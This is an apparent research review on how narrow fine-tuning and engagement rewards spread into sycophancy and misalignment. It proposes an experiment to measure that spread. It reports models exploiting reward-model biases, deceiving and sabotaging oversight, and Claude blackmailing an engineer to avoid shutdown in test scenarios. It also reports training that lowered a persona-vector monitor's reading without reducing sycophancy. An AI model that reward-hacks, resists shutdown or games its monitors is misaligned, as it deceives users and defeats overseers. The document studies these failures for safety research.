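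In their persona study, OpenAI researchers found a more limited spread in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it had become more deceptive, hallucinated more and was more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active.

If the effects of engagement training spread in a similar way, we should expect related faults, such as excessive praise or agreement with false claims, rather than advice to rob banks. A standard test for malice would miss these faults, much as standard benchmarks missed harmful advice from assistants trained on simulated users' ratings.

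### Exploiting quirks that training left out

An experiment at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to exploit some of a reward model's biases will start to exploit others. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about the biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and to answers that recommend films.

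The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers that exploited more of the biases. They trained on 46 biases and held out five, removing any training example in which a classifier found that one of the five applied. Finally, they wrote 100 prompts for each held-out bias and for five of the 46 trained ones. After DPO, the model exploited both groups of biases more, so the habit had spread to the held-out ones.

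The spread had limits, though. The documents had also described the held-out biases, so the model already had information about them. It had learned to act on that information in new cases, not to discover new biases. When the researchers instead described a new bias in a news article inside the prompt, the model exploited it only slightly more often than a similar preference attributed to someone else, and the difference could be due to chance.

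The training method also mattered. Fine-tuning on only the high-scoring answers increased exploitation of the trained biases but reduced it for the held-out ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter may have left in some examples where a held-out bias applied but the answer ignored it, so a model imitating those examples would learn to ignore the bias too. With DPO, neither answer in a pair would have exploited the held-out bias, so comparing them wouldn't teach the model to ignore it.

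A model trained on hearts also starts with relevant knowledge, because the web is full of advice on how to please people. It might use that knowledge in conversations unlike the ones it trained on. But nobody would give it documents stating what the reward favours, so this would probably happen less easily than in the experiment.

### Measuring a trait with persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes its use for monitoring and controlling traits. To find the vector for sycophancy, researchers have the model answer the same questions under two system prompts, one that asks it to flatter and one that asks it to be honest. At a chosen layer of the network, the vector is

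v = (average activity under the flattering prompt) − (average activity under the honest prompt)

Researchers can then measure how far the activity for any new answer points along v. If this number rises during training, the model may be becoming more sycophantic, even if nobody has written a test that would catch it. Wang and colleagues found a similar early warning in their toxic persona feature, which became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%.

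This kind of measurement is less reliable when the training penalises the trait. In one project, a student trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice science questions in which the user always believed the wrong answer. One version earned a reward only for correct answers. For another version, a second model read each answer and scored it for sycophancy, and the student subtracted that score from the reward.

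With the penalty, the judge's sycophancy score fell by 4.4 points out of 100 in one run and 7.5 in another. But the measurement along the persona vector rose slightly in both runs, by about a tenth of its usual variation between answers. The same rise appeared when the original model processed the trained model's answers, so it was caused by the wording of the answers, not by hidden sycophancy in the trained model's weights.

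The student then added the vector measurement to the penalty. The measurement fell by more than one standard deviation, but the judge's score hardly changed, so training had lowered the measurement without making the model noticeably less sycophantic. These were small effects in one model on one task, but they are a good reason to keep at least one measure of sycophancy out of the reward.

### Training that stays narrow

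Anthropic's attempts to improve Claude provide the best evidence that training can fail to spread. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional scenarios where it could do something unethical, such as blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant never acted unethically lowered the rate only to 15%.

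The rate of misbehaviour on the original test fell to about 3% when the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But this training, which used scenarios very similar to the test, did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so the test results overstated the improvement.

A much smaller set of quite different conversations worked as well on the test and better on the audits. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten before training to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

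Narrow training therefore spreads in some cases and not in others. One possible reason is that many kinds of character would pass up a chance to commit blackmail, including one that didn't notice it. Fewer would explain why blackmail is wrong, so training on such explanations may teach the model more about how to behave elsewhere. An engagement reward offers no such explanation, but it could still consistently favour one kind of character across thousands of conversations.

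In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives a more general assessment from Anthropic that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that work on Claude's character has often affected only narrow contexts. This summarizes one team's experience and is not an experiment, but it should count for more than another result from a 7-billion-parameter model because it concerns some of the most capable models in use.

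OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar result with harmful material. A model trained on documents about misaligned AI became less aligned on tests that resembled those documents, but not on more realistic chat and agent tests. The effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning.

### Limiting the spread during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to prevent emergent misalignment while still letting the model learn its task. Three of them reduced it by more than 90% on average:

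- The simplest was a KL penalty, calculated on the training examples.
- Preventive steering added an "evil" persona vector to the model's activity during training, then removed it afterwards. Since the vector already supplied the trait, the weights had less reason to change in that direction.
- Mixing in ordinary examples increased the training data by 5%. The researchers chose examples that misaligned models found much less likely than the aligned model did, and left out refusals.

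The table shows what percentage of Qwen2.5 7B's answers were misaligned, first on general questions and then on questions about the training subject. It excludes incoherent answers, which were common in some cases.

| Training | Code | Legal advice | Medical advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 / 3.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 1.9 |
| Harmful examples only | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
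| With KL penalty | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| With preventive steering | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 |
| With selected ordinary examples | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty limited the spread partly by limiting how much the model learned from the training data. On the trained subjects, it reduced misaligned answers by 31% to 62%. That is desirable when the data contains harmful advice, but the penalty also limits useful learning. The researchers trained the model on arithmetic in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning brought its accuracy to between 30% and 38% on the three versions of this task, but with the penalty, accuracy never exceeded 1%.

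The penalty impaired performance less on more realistic tasks. It didn't reduce accuracy on reading questions in Faroese, a language the model had rarely seen. In reinforcement learning on mathematical word problems, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without the penalty and to 88% with it. The model did not improve with preventive steering. Its accuracy stayed at 66% with weak steering and fell to 38% with strong steering. This is a serious problem for using preventive steering against sycophancy, because engagement training often uses reinforcement learning.

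Meta's training for heart reactions also included a KL penalty, but the chatbot's tone still changed. A developer who wants more hearts has a reason to keep the penalty's weight low.

Mixing in ordinary examples almost eliminated the spread without affecting the trained behaviour. This may help explain why safety data did so little for the assistants trained on simulated users' ratings, since their harmful advice was the trained behaviour. In engagement training, ordinary examples might keep an assistant's code reviews honest but not stop it from learning to gush in casual chat when that is rewarded. Nobody has tried this, and most figures in the comparison come from single training runs.

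### Undoing the change

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a little further training could reverse emergent misalignment. They took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. (A summary in the paper gives 200 as the number of examples needed for full suppression.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%.

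These scores overstate the recovery. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to the original level after 180 steps of further training. Training on health advice, which is unrelated to coding, stopped most of the misbehaviour outside coding, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. A developer who tries to undo engagement training should test the trained task separately from the others, because recovery in one doesn't guarantee recovery in the other.

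Further training repaired much less of the harm from popular posts than from insecure code, even with far more data. The two cases differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that insecure code mostly changed the kind of answers GPT-4o gave, while the posts also damaged reasoning. A change in tone or agreeableness seems closer to the insecure-code case, so it may be fairly easy to reverse.

There is also encouraging evidence that further training can reduce sycophancy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed further training to correct ten faults, including sycophancy. The best methods substantially reduced the faults, and the improvements carried over to separate benchmarks, longer conversations and larger models. However, the faults hadn't come from engagement training, whose effects could be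 easier or harder to reverse.

Easy reversal also means good behaviour may not last. Kaczér and colleagues report that after a KL penalty has suppressed emergent misalignment, a little training without the penalty can bring it out. Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements from training on documents about Claude's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it strengthened the improvements and didn't test whether they would survive training that worked against them.

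A trait can also persist by passing to a new model through training data that an older model wrote. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini had picked up this way, including confusion about dates. Removing the suspect examples often didn't remove the trait. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples had no effect, but replacing their answers with a different model's did. If an engagement-trained assistant writes the training data for its successor, filtering out the most gushing answers may not stop the successor from gushing.

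### An experiment on engagement rewards

A direct test of spillover would train a model on one kind of conversation, using rewards based on a real audience's feedback, and look for changes in other kinds. Researchers outside the large companies don't have Meta's heart data, but they could train a reward model only on Chatbot Arena votes about casual chat, then use it to train an open assistant on casual chat alone.

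They would need to train three versions from the same starting model, with the same prompts, number of steps and KL penalty:

- The audience version gets the score that the reward model gives each answer.
- The shuffled version gets the same scores, randomly reassigned among the answers to each prompt. On average, no trait earns an advantage, so any consistent change must come from the training process itself.
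- The tone version gets a score from a sentiment classifier. Comparing it with the audience version would help to show whether a brighter tone is enough to cause the other changes.

A model that moves further from its starting point may change more on every test, so the researchers should also compare versions at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could help show whether the votes directly favoured agreement or whether agreement rose along with something else.

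The tests should cover tasks at increasing distances from casual chat, and score tone and sycophancy separately:

- emotional support for people who are partly at fault
- feedback on poems and essays of known quality
- factual questions in which the user states a false belief
- reviews of computer code with planted errors

For each test j, the spillover is

Sⱼ = Mⱼ(audience) − Mⱼ(shuffled)

where Mⱼ is the average score on that test, such as the share of false beliefs the model accepts. The starting model's score isn't needed for this comparison, but it would show how much the training process changes the model by itself.

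Most of the money should go on repeated training runs rather than longer tests. Suppose a model accepts 30% of false beliefs, and the rate varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With ten runs of each version and 1,000 questions per run, the 95% margin of error on Sⱼ is about 3.1 points. Asking ten times as many questions would reduce it only to 2.9 points. Many of the engagement studies had only one run of each version, which would not be enough to distinguish a 5-point effect from ordinary variation between runs.

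To look inside the model, researchers could calculate persona vectors for warmth and sycophancy from the starting model, then have every version process both a fixed set of answers and its own. A difference along these vectors on the fixed answers would mean that training had changed how the model represents the same text. If the difference appeared only on each version's own answers, the model would be writing different text.

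The researchers could then use the same models to measure how persistent the change is. They would first ask for blunt answers in the system prompt, then remove that instruction and fine-tune each version on increasing numbers of the starting model's own answers, from about 100 to 10,000. They would do the same with the shuffled version, so that any damage from the repair itself would show up in both.

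Once the audience version matched the shuffled version on every test, the researchers would train both on the audience reward. If the audience version returned to its earlier behavior in far fewer steps than the shuffled version took to learn it, the repair would have hidden the change without removing it.
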